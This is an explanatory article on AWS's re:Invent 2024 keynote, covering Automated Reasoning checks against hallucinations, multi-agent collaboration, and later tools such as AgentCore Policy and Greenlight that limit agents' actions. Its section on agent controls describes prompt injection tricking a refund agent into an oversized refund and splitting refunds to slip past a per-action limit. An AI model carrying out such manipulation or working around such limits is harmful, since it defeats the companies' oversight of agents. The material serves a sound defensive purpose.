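# Matt Garman's re:Invent 2024 keynote: Bedrock safeguards, AI agents, Trainium2 and Nova

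## What did Garman say at re:Invent 2024, and what did he mean by trustworthy AI?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rents computing power, storage, databases and software to other organisations over the internet. It announces most of its new products at re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas. On 3 December 2024 Matt Garman gave his first re:Invent keynote as chief executive of AWS. Much of it concerned servers, storage and databases, but in the middle he turned to generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. He argued that companies were keeping it out of their most important work because it sometimes got facts wrong. He then announced Automated Reasoning checks, a tool that tests a model's output against a company's rules.

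Garman joined Amazon as an intern in 2005 and became the first product manager at AWS. According to SVG Europe's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2024), he took over as chief executive in June 2024. He told the audience that almost 60,000 people had come to Las Vegas and another 400,000 were watching online. AWS later put attendance at over 54,000.

The AI part of the talk centred on Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives companies access to models from several makers, including Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon itself, along with tools for building applications on them. Running a trained model to get an output, as happens each time a customer asks a chatbot a question, is called inference. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it is a problem mainly because it reads like a true one. Bedrock Guardrails are configurable safeguards that check a model's inputs and outputs,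 for instance by filtering harmful content or blocking certain topics.

### The running order

On its page for the video, AWS marks the times of sixteen announcements. These nine give the order of the talk:

| Time | Announcement | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0:23:14 | Trainium2 servers | Rented servers that run on Amazon's own AI chips |
| 0:42:27 | S3 Tables | Storage for large analytical tables |
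| 0:59:44 | Aurora DSQL | A database that stays consistent across distant regions |
| 1:17:30 | Model Distillation | A way to train a small model on a large model's answers |
| 1:23:51 | Automated Reasoning checks | A test of a model's statements against a company's rules |
| 1:28:05 | Multi-agent collaboration | A way for several AI agents to divide up a task |
| 1:48:17 | Amazon Nova | Amazon's own family of AI models |
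| 2:01:41 | Amazon Q Developer agents | AI help with testing, documenting and reviewing code |
| 2:41:53 | SageMaker Lakehouse | Common access to a company's scattered data |

Garman announced nothing new in Bedrock for the first hour and seventeen minutes of the keynote. That part focused on computing, storage and databases, though it also covered the Trainium2 chips, which are built to run AI, and a guest from Apple described training Apple's models on AWS. The times mark announcements, so they don't show exactly how long each part lasted. But everything Garman said about guardrails, hallucinations and the new checks fell between the announcements of Model Distillation and multi-agent collaboration, so it took less than eleven minutes of a nearly three-hour talk.

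Garman likes to describe AWS as a supplier of "building blocks", separate components that customers combine as they please, so he covered three familiar ones first and then presented inference as the next. In an on-stage conversation the next day, which AWS (2025) published, he said he had wanted to stress how much the company still invested in the older services, because generative AI was "such a shiny object" that people forgot about them.

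### From trial to production

SiliconANGLE's *Scaling up* (2024) quotes Garman's prediction that inference will be "a core building block for every single application". He expected "generative AI applications" to stop being a separate category, because ordinary software would use models too. If he is right, companies cannot confine the technology to uses where its errors do no harm, because a model built into a claims system, for example, can cause mistakes in handling claims.

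Garman said Bedrock was for companies that wanted to get past the proof of concept, a small trial that shows an idea can work. His example was the biotechnology company Genentech, whose scientists use a Bedrock system to search a huge library of papers and the company's own cell data. A search that had taken many weeks now took minutes, and the system cited its sources. AWS (2024) reported in a press release that day that Bedrock had tens of thousands of customers, 4.7 times as many as a year earlier.

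Garman said that models sometimes get things wrong, and that while "90 percent was okay" in the trials of the previous year or two, as BetaKit's *Wrong answers only* quotes him, it is not okay in a production application. Ernest Chiang's *Think in Context* transcribes his example of a man who finds water all over his bathroom floor in the morning. The man goes to his insurer's website to ask whether his policy covers the leak, and the insurer has to answer correctly.

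The same model may be wrong as often in a trial as in production, but in the trial an engineer notes the wrong answer, while in production a policyholder relies on it and calls a plumber. An insurer that answered 10,000 such questions at 90% accuracy would misinform 1,000 people.

Garman gave no source for the 90%, and it is better read as a figure of speech than as a measurement. He also didn't mention how often an insurer's own staff get the same questions wrong, a comparison an insurer would surely make. He was less demanding the next day, when he praised AI in call centres and said customers liked not having to wait "for a person to bumble around for an answer".

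There is some evidence that hallucinations do damage, but it does not show how far they explain the gap between trials and production. In TechTarget's *AI takeaways from AWS re:Invent 2024*, the analyst Mark Beccue cited a survey by his firm, Enterprise Strategy Group, in which 37% of organisations with generative AI in production or at the proof-of-concept stage reported negative effects from hallucinations. The figure is self-reported and does not measure how bad the effects were. It also does not count the companies that held back a launch for fear of hallucinations, which is what Garman claimed was happening.

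Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for AI and data, gave a longer list of obstacles that week in Runtime's *Swami Sivasubramanian* (2024). He said customers struggled to run inference at scale, their data was not ready for models to search, and their guardrails worked poorly on anything but text. He listed hallucination last and called it a "real big fear", especially in regulated industries. Customers there told him they were almost 99% finished and that the last one percent took longest, because they could not risk a mistake.

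Garman himself gave yet another answer the day after the keynote, when Kim Majerus, an AWS colleague, asked him what gets an enterprise from proof of concept to full production. He talked about data, permissions, security, auditing and return on investment. He said teams build their trials quickly without connecting them to the company's real systems, and then almost have to "start over from scratch". Neither of them mentioned hallucinations. Together, these accounts suggest that hallucinations are the main barrier where a question has a definite right answer and a wrong one is expensive, and that elsewhere the barrier is mostly cost and the work of connecting AI to company systems. The keynote focused on hallucinations, which AWS had a new product to address.

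Andy Jassy, who ran AWS before he became Amazon's chief executive in 2021, came on stage later and described the same gap as an engineering problem. He said Amazon had built or was building almost 1,000 generative AI applications and had learned that builders take a great model, do a little work on it and believe they have finished when they are only about 70% of the way there. Customers, he said, "don't take kindly to apps that have 30% wonkiness". The remaining work is guardrails, fluent wording, a good interface, quick responses and a tolerable cost.

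He first uses his number for the share of the work a builder has done, and later for the share of the time an application behaves properly. In an interview the same week, reported by SiliconANGLE (2024), he spoke explicitly of "30% error rates or wonkiness". So Jassy's 70%, Garman's 90% and Sivasubramanian's 99% shouldn't be compared as if they measured the same thing. Jassy's point that people judge the whole application, and that a better model fixes only part of it, still holds despite the loose numbers. Amazon's rebuilt customer service chatbot, for instance, predicts when a customer is getting frustrated and might need a person.

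### What trust covered

On stage, Garman described particular properties that a business would want from AI, and he argued at length for one of them, accuracy. He did not use the word "trust" in the Bedrock part of his talk. AWS used it in the press release, where it said that hallucinations limit the trust companies can place in generative AI.

Another was staying on topic. Garman again used an insurer as his example, in a passage quoted in Kerravala's *Nine notable innovations from AWS CEO Matt Garman's re:Invent keynote*. He said Guardrails let a company put "responsible AI checks" in place, and described a chatbot that answers questions about insurance policies but will not discuss politics or give health care advice. In this example, "responsible AI" means keeping the chatbot to the company's business, though the phrase usually covers much more, such as bias and a system's effects on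 people who never chose to use it.

The two insurance examples concern different failures, and a safeguard against one does little to prevent the other. Refusing every question about elections doesn't stop a chatbot from wrongly telling a customer that the policy covers the leak, and it can still give medical advice even if it understands the policy perfectly. This is why Garman presented hallucinations as "one more problem" after explaining Guardrails.

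He also promised that Bedrock would keep a company's data secure and access to it private, arguing that this data sets the company's applications apart. He made a similar promise that employees could not use Amazon Q Business, an assistant that searches a company's internal documents, to reach files they lacked permission to open elsewhere. Bedrock's document search also returns the source of each piece of information so that a reader can check it.

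All of this concerns a business customer's trust in a product it has bought. People who might use a model to do harm came up mainly in the guests' remarks. Jassy mentioned watermarks and content moderation in Amazon's new image and video generators, and Jen Tejada, chief executive of PagerDuty, which makes software for handling outages, credited Guardrails with keeping harmful content down. Chiang's transcript contains no passage on AI systems slipping out of human control. It condenses roughly the first half-hour, for which the entries in TechRadar's live blog, *AWS re:Invent 2024* (2024), deal with start-ups, chips and cloud security. BetaKit reports that elsewhere at the conference Andrew Ng, an AI researcher on Amazon's board, called Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's warnings that AI threatens humanity a "distraction".

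### How the talk went down

Reporters differed on the keynote's focus. SiliconANGLE treated the AI news as the main story. Runtime, a business technology newsletter, divided the talk into two parts and thought the first, on computing, storage and databases, was a response to complaints from customers, partners and even employees who were tired of hearing about little except generative AI. One such complaint appeared in Last Week in AWS, whose author advises large companies on their AWS bills and wrote that at an AWS event earlier in 2024, the part of the keynote about anything other than generative AI "simply didn't exist".

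By that measure, Garman judged his audience well. InfoQ's *From Aurora DSQL to Amazon Nova* (2024) found that the database announcement excited the community most. CRN's *AWS CEO re:Invent Keynote* (2024) picked out his seven boldest remarks, none of which concerned hallucinations. They dealt with chips, storage, databases, moving off Windows and VMware, and credits for start-ups.

Runtime liked his plain manner but thought the keynote "didn't really break new ground". It also reported a mixed view from Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk. He said AWS has always been better at basic components than at finished products, so returning to components suits its existing customers, but there are now so many that they are hard to manage. Garman accepted part of this criticism in a question session reported in Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2024*. He said that letting teams invent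 separately keeps them fast but also "introduces some complexity for customers".

On AI, analysts mostly compared AWS with its own recent past. In *re:Invent 2023* (2023), the research firm Forrester called that year's AI announcements underwhelming and found no decisive answer to Microsoft. Its *What we saw at AWS re:Invent 2024* (2024) said that generative AI may have caught AWS off guard, but that the company was now coming for its competitors "from every possible angle".

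Beccue, in TechTarget, called AWS pragmatic rather than a laggard, because it had focused on its customers' two biggest worries, cost and accuracy. At that point, he cared less about whether the new tools could do what Amazon claimed than about the fact that Amazon was trying. That standard is generous for a product AWS was offering to hospitals and insurers, and Beccue's firm does business with technology vendors. BetaKit, whose reporter travelled at Amazon's expense, pointed out that Microsoft and Google had released similar features earlier in the year. It also quoted Pradeep Prabhakaran of the model maker Cohere, who said of the industry in general that hallucination is "an inherent characteristic" of language models. He advised building applications with a constant feedback loop, so that someone can still check an answer that looks wrong.

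ITPro's *AWS re:Invent 2024 live* (2024) reported that the crowd applauded Automated Reasoning checks enthusiastically, and its reporter thought the feature could be a game changer "if it's successful".

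## How do Automated Reasoning checks work, and can they make an answer certain?

Automated Reasoning checks were the feature that drew the applause. In the passage Chiang transcribes, Garman said that a company that had set them up could be "100% sure" of sending accurate results to its customers. The checks do contain a mathematical proof, but it covers only one step. Language models handle the steps before it, and they can make mistakes that the proof does not reveal.

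### Automated reasoning before chatbots

In automated reasoning, a computer uses mathematical logic to prove or disprove statements about a system or a set of rules. Testing a program shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone tried, while a proof covers every possible input.

AWS had used the technique for about ten years before the keynote, for example to check access permissions. A company writes rules about who may open which files in its AWS account, and the combined effect of many rules is hard to see. AWS's *Prove it* describes Zelkova, an engine that turns the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true at the same time. An engineer can then check whether the rules would allow any request from an outsider. If the solver shows that no such request can exist, the files are closed to outsiders.

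AWS's storage service, S3, has a setting, based on this method, that blocks public access to a customer's files. Neha Rungta of AWS said in AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024) that the files would not become public "today or any time in the future", even as AWS adds new features. Garman said AWS engineers also check much of S3's own software this way before they release it, including how it behaves when something unexpected happens.

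Access rules and software already have an exact meaning, because programmers write them in formal languages. An insurer's policies and its customers' questions are in English, so a person or a program has to translate both into logic before a solver can use them.

### From a document to a finding

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes AWS's design. A later version, by An, Bayless and colleagues, names the product and gives detailed results.

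A company uploads a document. The system splits it into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables (such as the length of a delay) and rules that connect them. The system then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. When An and colleagues uploaded a 274-page document, they got 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

People then check the rules. They can read them in structured English, write sample questions with the expected results, or review situations the solver generates and mark any that should be impossible. Garman said this tuning usually took "about 20 or 30 minutes". An and colleagues needed several person-hours for one airline's refund policy.

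When a customer asks something, three language models separately translate the question and the chatbot's answer into logic. Each translation has premises, which are the facts of the case, and a claim, which is what the answer asserts. By default all three translations must agree before the solver tests the claim. The system then returns one or more of these findings, which AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains:

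| Finding | What it means |
|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and the premises |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts them |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim may be true or false, depending on something unstated |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or the rules contradict one another |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translations differ too much to continue |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text does not fit the variables |
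| TOO_COMPLEX | There is too much to process in the time allowed |

### Garman's leak, worked through

Suppose the insurer in Garman's bathroom example had a policy document with only three rules. These rules are invented, and a real policy would have many more.

1. If the leak has lasted at most 14 days and the home has stood empty for at most 30 days, the policy covers the damage.
2. If the leak has lasted more than 14 days, the policy does not cover the damage.
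3. If the home has stood empty for more than 30 days, the policy does not cover the damage.

Write d for the days the leak has lasted, e for the days the home has stood empty, and c for "the policy covers the damage". The rules become:

- (d ≤ 14 and e ≤ 30) ⇒ c
- d > 14 ⇒ not c
- e > 30 ⇒ not c

A customer writes that a pipe burst this morning and that she has been at home all month. The chatbot tells her she is covered. Her message gives the premises d = 0 and e = 0, and the chatbot's answer gives the claim c. To prove the claim, the solver assumes "not c" and searches for values that also fit the rules and premises. The first rule makes c true, so no such values exist and the finding is VALID.

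Another customer says the pipe under his sink has been dripping for two months, and the chatbot gives him the same answer. Now d is about 60, so the second rule excludes coverage and the finding is INVALID. The system also returns the rule the answer broke.

The customer in Garman's example has said only that there is water on the floor. Under these rules, he is covered if the pipe burst overnight, but not if it has been seeping behind the tiles for three weeks. A "yes" from the chatbot is therefore SATISFIABLE, and the system returns one scenario in which it is right and one in which it is wrong. No check could prove a plain yes or no to the question as Garman put it on stage, so the chatbot should ask how long the pipe has been leaking.

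Missing conditions can be much harder to spot than this. In an example from An and colleagues, a chatbot wrongly tells a pensioner with $35.40 that she can't afford to enter a park in the low season. The park sells credits for 60 cents that each count for a dollar at the gate, so she could get in for just under $35.34 by buying 15 of them. Two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the combination that made it wrong.

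### Where mistakes get in

If the solver works properly, its conclusion follows from the formulas it received, but those formulas may not match the insurer's policy or the customer's situation.

The rules can be wrong. If a model copied "14 days" as "40 days", the solver would prove that a month-old leak was covered. Sometimes the document is unclear. Under the airline policy, a delay of at least five hours could qualify a passenger for a refund, but only the airline can settle whether that includes passengers who flew anyway, because the policy doesn't make it clear.

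The variables can also leave something out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The system might return VALID if no variable records whether a note is genuine. Likewise, the three invented rules would cover a man who broke his own pipe with a hammer this morning, because none of them mentions deliberate damage. AWS says the system can sometimes point out the words it left untranslated, so the insurer might notice the hammer.

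*NeuroSTAR* (2026) suggests how much this matters for real rules. Its system correctly translated 96% and 100% of the sentences in two carefully filtered sets. On driving law, however, it was limited mainly by a vocabulary that lacked terms for what the law described.

Finally, the models can mistranslate the question or the answer. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), which has several AWS co-authors, compared 950 language-model translations with reference versions. It found 260 that ran properly and gave the expected verdict but meant something different, as can happen when "greater than" turns into "less than". A sensible verdict is therefore poor evidence of a faithful translation. The share is not an error rate for Amazon's product, since the study used other problems and left out translations that failed to run.

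Asking several models helps because they are unlikely to make the same random slip, but it helps less when the wording itself is misleading. *FCP* (2026) reports a case in which a program had to reject any payment that would take a gift card over $500, and the instructions left unclear whether a $5 bonus counted. Independent translators agreed on a wrong reading, and the system issued three false certificates, compared with 87 true ones across the study.

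In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) tested a looser form of agreement at AWS, in which the most common translation is chosen. For 5 of the 20 security statements that experts reviewed, this produced a rule that was unsafe to rely on. Their own method sorts the candidate rules from strict to lax and asks a model only about the difference between neighbouring rules. It chose a safe rule for all 20 statements, but they confirmed at least three unsafe choices among 152 further statements.

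Smaller models would make translation faster and cheaper, but they are still weak at it. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on the output of a larger one. It translated 44% of a set of logic problems exactly right on the first try, and 55% at least once in ten tries.

### What the "99%" measures

AWS released the checks to all customers in August 2025 and advertised them in the post *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which did not define the 99% figure. The closest published measurement is in the paper on the product's design, which came out three months later and reports "soundness" above 99%.

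Soundness in this sense is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. An and colleagues tested 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies three times each. About two-thirds of the pairs were correct. Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, so soundness was 99.4%. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

The gap arises because the system rarely approves an answer. It marked correct answers VALID in only 169 of 1,131 decisions (14.9%) and wrong answers VALID in 10 of 558 (1.8%), so 94.4% of its VALID decisions were correct.

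An and colleagues ran other methods on the same pairs. SelfCheckGPT looks for inconsistencies between a model's repeated answers, and LINC is an earlier research system that also translates text into logic.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted (of 558) | Correct answers confirmed (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agreeing | 10 | 169 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 |
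| Three language models as judges, all agreeing | 30 | 366 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 |
| LINC | 1 | 75 |

An and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that approved nothing would have perfect soundness, so they also report the share of correct answers that their tool confirms. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. That is reasonable, but few readers would guess that "99% verification accuracy" is based on how often requests get wrong approvals.

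At Garman's figure of 90% accuracy, 9,000 of every 10,000 answers would be correct and 1,000 would be wrong. At the rates in this test, the checks would approve about 1,345 of the correct answers and 18 of the wrong ones, so almost 99% of approved answers would be correct. The remaining 8,600 or so would need to be rewritten or handled by a member of staff.

Real results could be better or worse. Nobody had corrected the rules in this test, and correction helps. On the airline policy, it raised the share of correct answers confirmed from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. But the airline test had only 18 wrong answers, and a system that approved one in ten wrong answers would still catch all 18 about 15% of the time. The researchers also made most of their wrong answers mechanically, for instance by deleting a condition, and they say real chatbot errors may look different.

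### What the application has to do

Automated Reasoning checks only report findings. Unlike Bedrock's content filters, they never block an answer, although Garman said they "prevent factual errors". Developers at the company using the checks have to write the code that decides whether to send the answer, change it, ask the customer a question or call in a person. An insurer that ignored the findings would send out the same mistakes as before.

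One option is to give the findings back to the chatbot. *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*, the AWS post that announced the preview, includes sample code that collects the rules an answer broke and prompts the model to rewrite the answer. An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, and after three rounds the share of VALID answers rose from 9% to 46%. Rewriting worked well for answers that contradicted a rule but badly for ambiguous ones, where the problem was often in the variables. An and colleagues used the same checks to judge the rewritten answers, so the 46% may include some wrong approvals.

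AWS documents other limits:

- The checks offer no protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a text.
- They do not detect answers that are off topic, and encoded text can stop them from evaluating a message at all.
- They work only in US English.
- They need the complete answer, so a chatbot cannot show its reply word by word as it writes. An and colleagues measured an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds.
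- Exponents and irrational numbers can cause a timeout.
- A source document can have at most 50,000 characters, though a company can split a longer one and merge the results.

### Doubts in 2024 and later improvements

Little evidence was available at launch. CGTN (2024) repeated TechCrunch's observation that AWS had provided no data showing that the tool was reliable. Peter van der Putten, head of the AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, said in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* that the feature was interesting and original but no "silver bullet". He expected it to help in narrow areas with known rules, and the tool's documented limits support his view.

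He also asked why a company would not simply give the rules to the chatbot. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025), in *VERAFI*, did this at AWS with a financial assistant. They used Automated Reasoning checks to write accounting rules and put those rules in the assistant's instructions, which raised its factual accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, to 94.7%. This helps, but the assistant can still misapply a rule it has read, so a company could sensibly give it the rules and also check its answers against them.

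AWS's later changes mostly concern the quality of the rules. The August 2025 release added automatic test scenarios and let customers save their tests and rerun them after each change. The system now also produces a fidelity report, which scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document and links each rule to its source sentences. In June 2026, AWS added two ways to refine a policy automatically (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). One rewrites variable descriptions that cause ambiguous translations. The other changes the policy until it passes the customer's tests, but a policy that wrongly covers deliberate damage can still pass if no test checks for that.

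AWS wrote in that announcement that the quality of the results "depends on how well a policy is defined". This claim is more careful than Garman's, and the evidence supports it.

### Was it the "first and only"?

Garman told the audience they could not get this capability anywhere else. Amazon made the claim in two forms in its press release. The broader one said that no other generative AI safeguard helped prevent factual errors caused by hallucinations. That was false. Tech Brew's *Amazon’s new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions* (2024) reported that five months earlier, AWS had introduced a check that compares an answer with a reference text, and had said it could cut hallucinations by as much as 75% in some tasks.

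Data Phoenix's *Automated Reasoning checks are the new Amazon Bedrock guardrail against hallucinations* called the feature very similar to Microsoft's Correction, which rewrites statements that a source document does not support. Leonid Feinberg, chief executive of Verax AI, told ITPro that Guardrails AI and Nvidia's NeMo had taken similar steps and that such tools had limited impact.

The narrower form of the claim, which added the words "using logically accurate and verifiable reasoning", is easier to defend. Comparing an answer with a source text can show that the two seem to agree, but it does not prove that a conclusion follows from a set of rules. Researchers had already combined language models with solvers in systems such as LINC, so the idea was not new. An and colleagues claim only the first commercial product of this kind from a major cloud provider, and none of the rivals named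 in 2024 is a counterexample.

AWS repeated the slogan in August 2025 but added the new figure, calling the checks the "first and only" solution to deliver "up to 99% verification accuracy". In February 2026 Byron Cook, one of the paper's authors, named four start-ups also building tools in this area and said that most makers of large language models were now working on combining models with logic, in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026).

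## What did the keynote promise about AI agents, and how are they kept within limits?

After announcing Automated Reasoning checks, Garman moved on to agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by calling software tools. A chatbot can tell a customer that her insurance covers a leak, while an agent could also open the claim and pay it. An agent's mistakes are therefore harder to catch in time, because it can send a wrong payment before anyone reviews the decision.

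AWS had offered Bedrock Agents since November 2023. A customer described a job in ordinary English, and a model broke it into steps and chose a tool for each. In the passage Chiang transcribes, Garman said these agents worked well for "a simple, isolated task", such as handling a sales order. Customers now wanted hundreds of agents working on one complex job at once, which he called "almost impossible to coordinate".

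### Opening a coffee shop

Garman's example was a global coffee chain that wants to know how risky a new location would be. One agent studies the world economy, another looks at the market, and a third projects the shop's finances. An employee can combine the results of a dozen agents by hand for one location, but the chain wants to compare hundreds, and the agents depend on each other's findings. Constellation Research's *AWS aims to make Amazon Bedrock your agentic AI point guard* quotes him as concluding that such a system becomes "completely unmanageable".

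Garman's answer was multi-agent collaboration, in which a supervisor agent coordinates several specialised agents. The supervisor controls which agents get confidential information, so the one reading public economic data does not need access to the chain's own sales figures. It also determines which tasks can run in parallel. The economy and market agents can run at the same time, for instance, but the financial projection has to wait for both. If agents return conflicting results, he said, the supervisor can "break ties".

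Garman didn't say how the supervisor settles disagreements between agents. The supervisor is itself a language model following written instructions, so it too can choose wrongly when one agent recommends a site and another advises against it. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* tells developers to give each agent a clear role that doesn't overlap with the others, which should leave the supervisor fewer disagreements to settle.

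AWS's *Introducing multi-agent collaboration capability for Amazon Bedrock (preview)* describes two modes. In supervisor mode, a supervisor agent analyses every request, divides up the work and decides from the replies whether the problem is solved. In "supervisor with routing" mode, a simple request, such as a question about the rent at one address, goes straight to one specialist agent, whose answer goes straight back to the user. If the request is complex or unclear, the supervisor takes over as in supervisor mode.

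### A week's work in an hour

Moody's, the credit-rating company, used an early version to build a proof of concept that wrote financial risk reports on companies. Garman said the agents did in one hour what took an employee about a week. According to AWS, Moody's was building separate agents for economic trends, a company's own risks and its position among competitors.

This suggests that the agents could finish the whole job quickly, but it doesn't show that the reports were good. AWS promised "more accurate risk assessments" but gave no error rate, and Garman didn't say how many reports Moody's had produced or how long an analyst needed to check one. If checking takes two eight-hour days, the time saved on a 40-hour week falls from 39 hours to 23. AWS also chose which customer to discuss, and a vendor has little reason to present a failed trial.

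AWS researchers published a test with success rates that month. In *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Shu, Das and colleagues (2024) wrote 90 scenarios, each with a list of statements that had to be true at the end. In one, a man wants a flight, a hotel and a cost estimate for a week's trip, and the agents must search for flights before booking one. The researchers compared a team of agents with a single agent that had all the team's tools, running both on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

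| Scenarios (30 of each) | Success, one agent | Success, team | Average wait for a reply, one agent | Average wait for a reply, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 60% | 90% | 14 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Mortgages | 80% | 90% | 9 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Software development | 53% | 90% | 53 seconds | 169 seconds |

The single agent more often picked the wrong tool or made up the details it entered. Dividing the work among several agents clearly helped in travel and software, though users waited two to three times as long. In mortgages, the results differed by only three scenarios, which could be due to chance.

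Language models also played the customers, simulated the tools and judged the results. Human judges who reviewed 90 conversations from an earlier version agreed with the model's overall verdict in 87% to 97% of cases, depending on the subject, so the judging seems sound. The simulated tools are a bigger concern, because a real booking system can fail in ways the simulation doesn't reproduce.

The largest team had nine specialists, so we can learn little from the test about the hundreds of agents Garman had in mind. He had also just called the same figure, 90%, good enough for a trial but not for production.

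### What checked the agents' actions?

The Automated Reasoning checks Garman announced that day applied proofs to statements. AWS named the consulting firm PwC as an early user, and PwC used the checks on its agents' responses.

Developers had other ways to limit what an agent did. Each agent in AWS's launch demonstration ran under a "service role", a set of permissions that determines which systems it can reach. Developers could attach Guardrails, or make an agent pause and hand a decision back to the company's own software. They could also review a record of each step afterwards.

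Permissions could keep an agent out of the refund system altogether. But once an agent had access, the model decided whether a $400 refund followed company policy, unless a developer had built the policy's limits into the refund system or made the agent stop for approval.

### From Bedrock Agents to AgentCore

Multi-agent collaboration became generally available on 10 March 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports multi-agent collaboration* (2025) lists several additions, including better monitoring, reusable templates for whole teams of agents, and payload referencing, which lets a supervisor agent pass on a long block of code by its label instead of rewriting it. In Shu and colleagues' software scenarios, payload referencing raised the success rate from 73% to 90%.

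Less than 17 months later, on 30 July 2026, AWS closed Bedrock Agents to new customers and renamed it Bedrock Agents Classic. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, accounts that had used the service in the previous 12 months could keep using it, with no planned end date, but AWS would not add new features or models.

The replacement is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which AWS released in preview in July 2025 and to all customers on 13 October. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025) describes a platform for building and running agents with any model and programming framework. It is more flexible than Bedrock Agents, but it has no full equivalent of the multi-agent collaboration feature Garman announced in 2024, when he said Bedrock made this kind of coordination "simple to do". In AgentCore, a supervisor can call other agents as if they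 were tools, but AWS says the routing mode "is not straightforward today" and that full multi-agent collaboration requires custom code.

AgentCore did add a check on agents' actions, called Policy. AWS announced a preview on 2 December 2025, almost exactly a year after the keynote (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025), and announced general availability on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An agent's requests to its tools pass through a gateway, which checks each one against the company's rules and allows or refuses it. Staff can write the rules in English, and the system converts them into Cedar, a formal language for access rules.

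VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt-level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore* reports AWS's example of a customer service agent that may refund up to $100 and must pass anything larger to a person. If someone used prompt injection to trick the agent into attempting a $400 refund, the gateway would still block it, because it checks only the request against the rule. It would not stop a fraudster from talking the agent into an undeserved $90 refund.

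That rule would also allow three refunds of $90 on the same order, since each is below the limit. To prevent this, a rule has to take earlier actions into account. HKU SPACE's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a repost of an AWS article, describes Dogwood, a language built on Cedar for writing such rules. A Dogwood rule can limit how often an agent does something, or require one step before another.

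### Garman's arithmetic

In his keynote on 1 December 2026, Garman launched a preview of AWS Greenlight, a service that applies automated reasoning to the rules agents must follow. Two years earlier, he had said that hallucinations kept companies from putting AI into production. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that he now said the obstacle was a lack of trust in agents. Many companies had people approve an agent's important decisions. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users felt this defeated the purpose of automation, because the agents were always waiting for approval.

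Garman argued that even rare errors add up over a long task. He said an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps leaves "about a 35% success rate". If each step goes right with a probability of 0.999, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 go right is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368

or about 37%, slightly better than he said. An agent with a 1% error rate reaches the same point after only 100 steps. To get through 99% of its thousand-step tasks without an error, an agent could make only about one error in every 100,000 steps.

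The 37% estimate assumes that one error ruins a task and that errors occur independently, but neither is quite true. Agents can notice a failed step and try again, and an agent that repaired nine out of ten errors would finish about 90% of its thousand-step tasks without an uncorrected error. Errors also tend to cluster, because an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may get everything after that wrong. The same number of errors then falls on fewer tasks, so more tasks have none. The estimate is still a reason for caution about long tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a real agent will succeed.

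Greenlight also addresses only some of these errors. It can block a payment that breaks a rule, but the bill stays unpaid until the agent or a person finds a proper way to pay it. Many errors also break no rule. For example, an agent could use an approved airline and stay within budget, but book a flight to Portland, Maine, for a customer who wanted Portland, Oregon.

### How Greenlight works

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations by default, so the retailer's staff first choose what to allow, perhaps the order database and the refund system. They also choose the documents and records that a language model will use to draft the rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). The model might use the refund handbook to draft one rule requiring a manager to approve any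 refund over $100 and another requiring the agent to check a customer's identity first.

Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to look for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could exceed its approved access. Staff can see which recorded actions a proposed rule would have blocked, and can reject the rule if, for example, it would have stopped hundreds of legitimate refunds last month.

Once staff approve the rules, Greenlight installs them in the AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source program that isolates an agent from other systems. Either one checks each tool call outside the agent and blocks any call that breaks a rule. The agent can't change the rules or get around them by reasoning that a case is an exception. Greenlight can later propose rule changes based on the agent's activity, but people have to approve those too.

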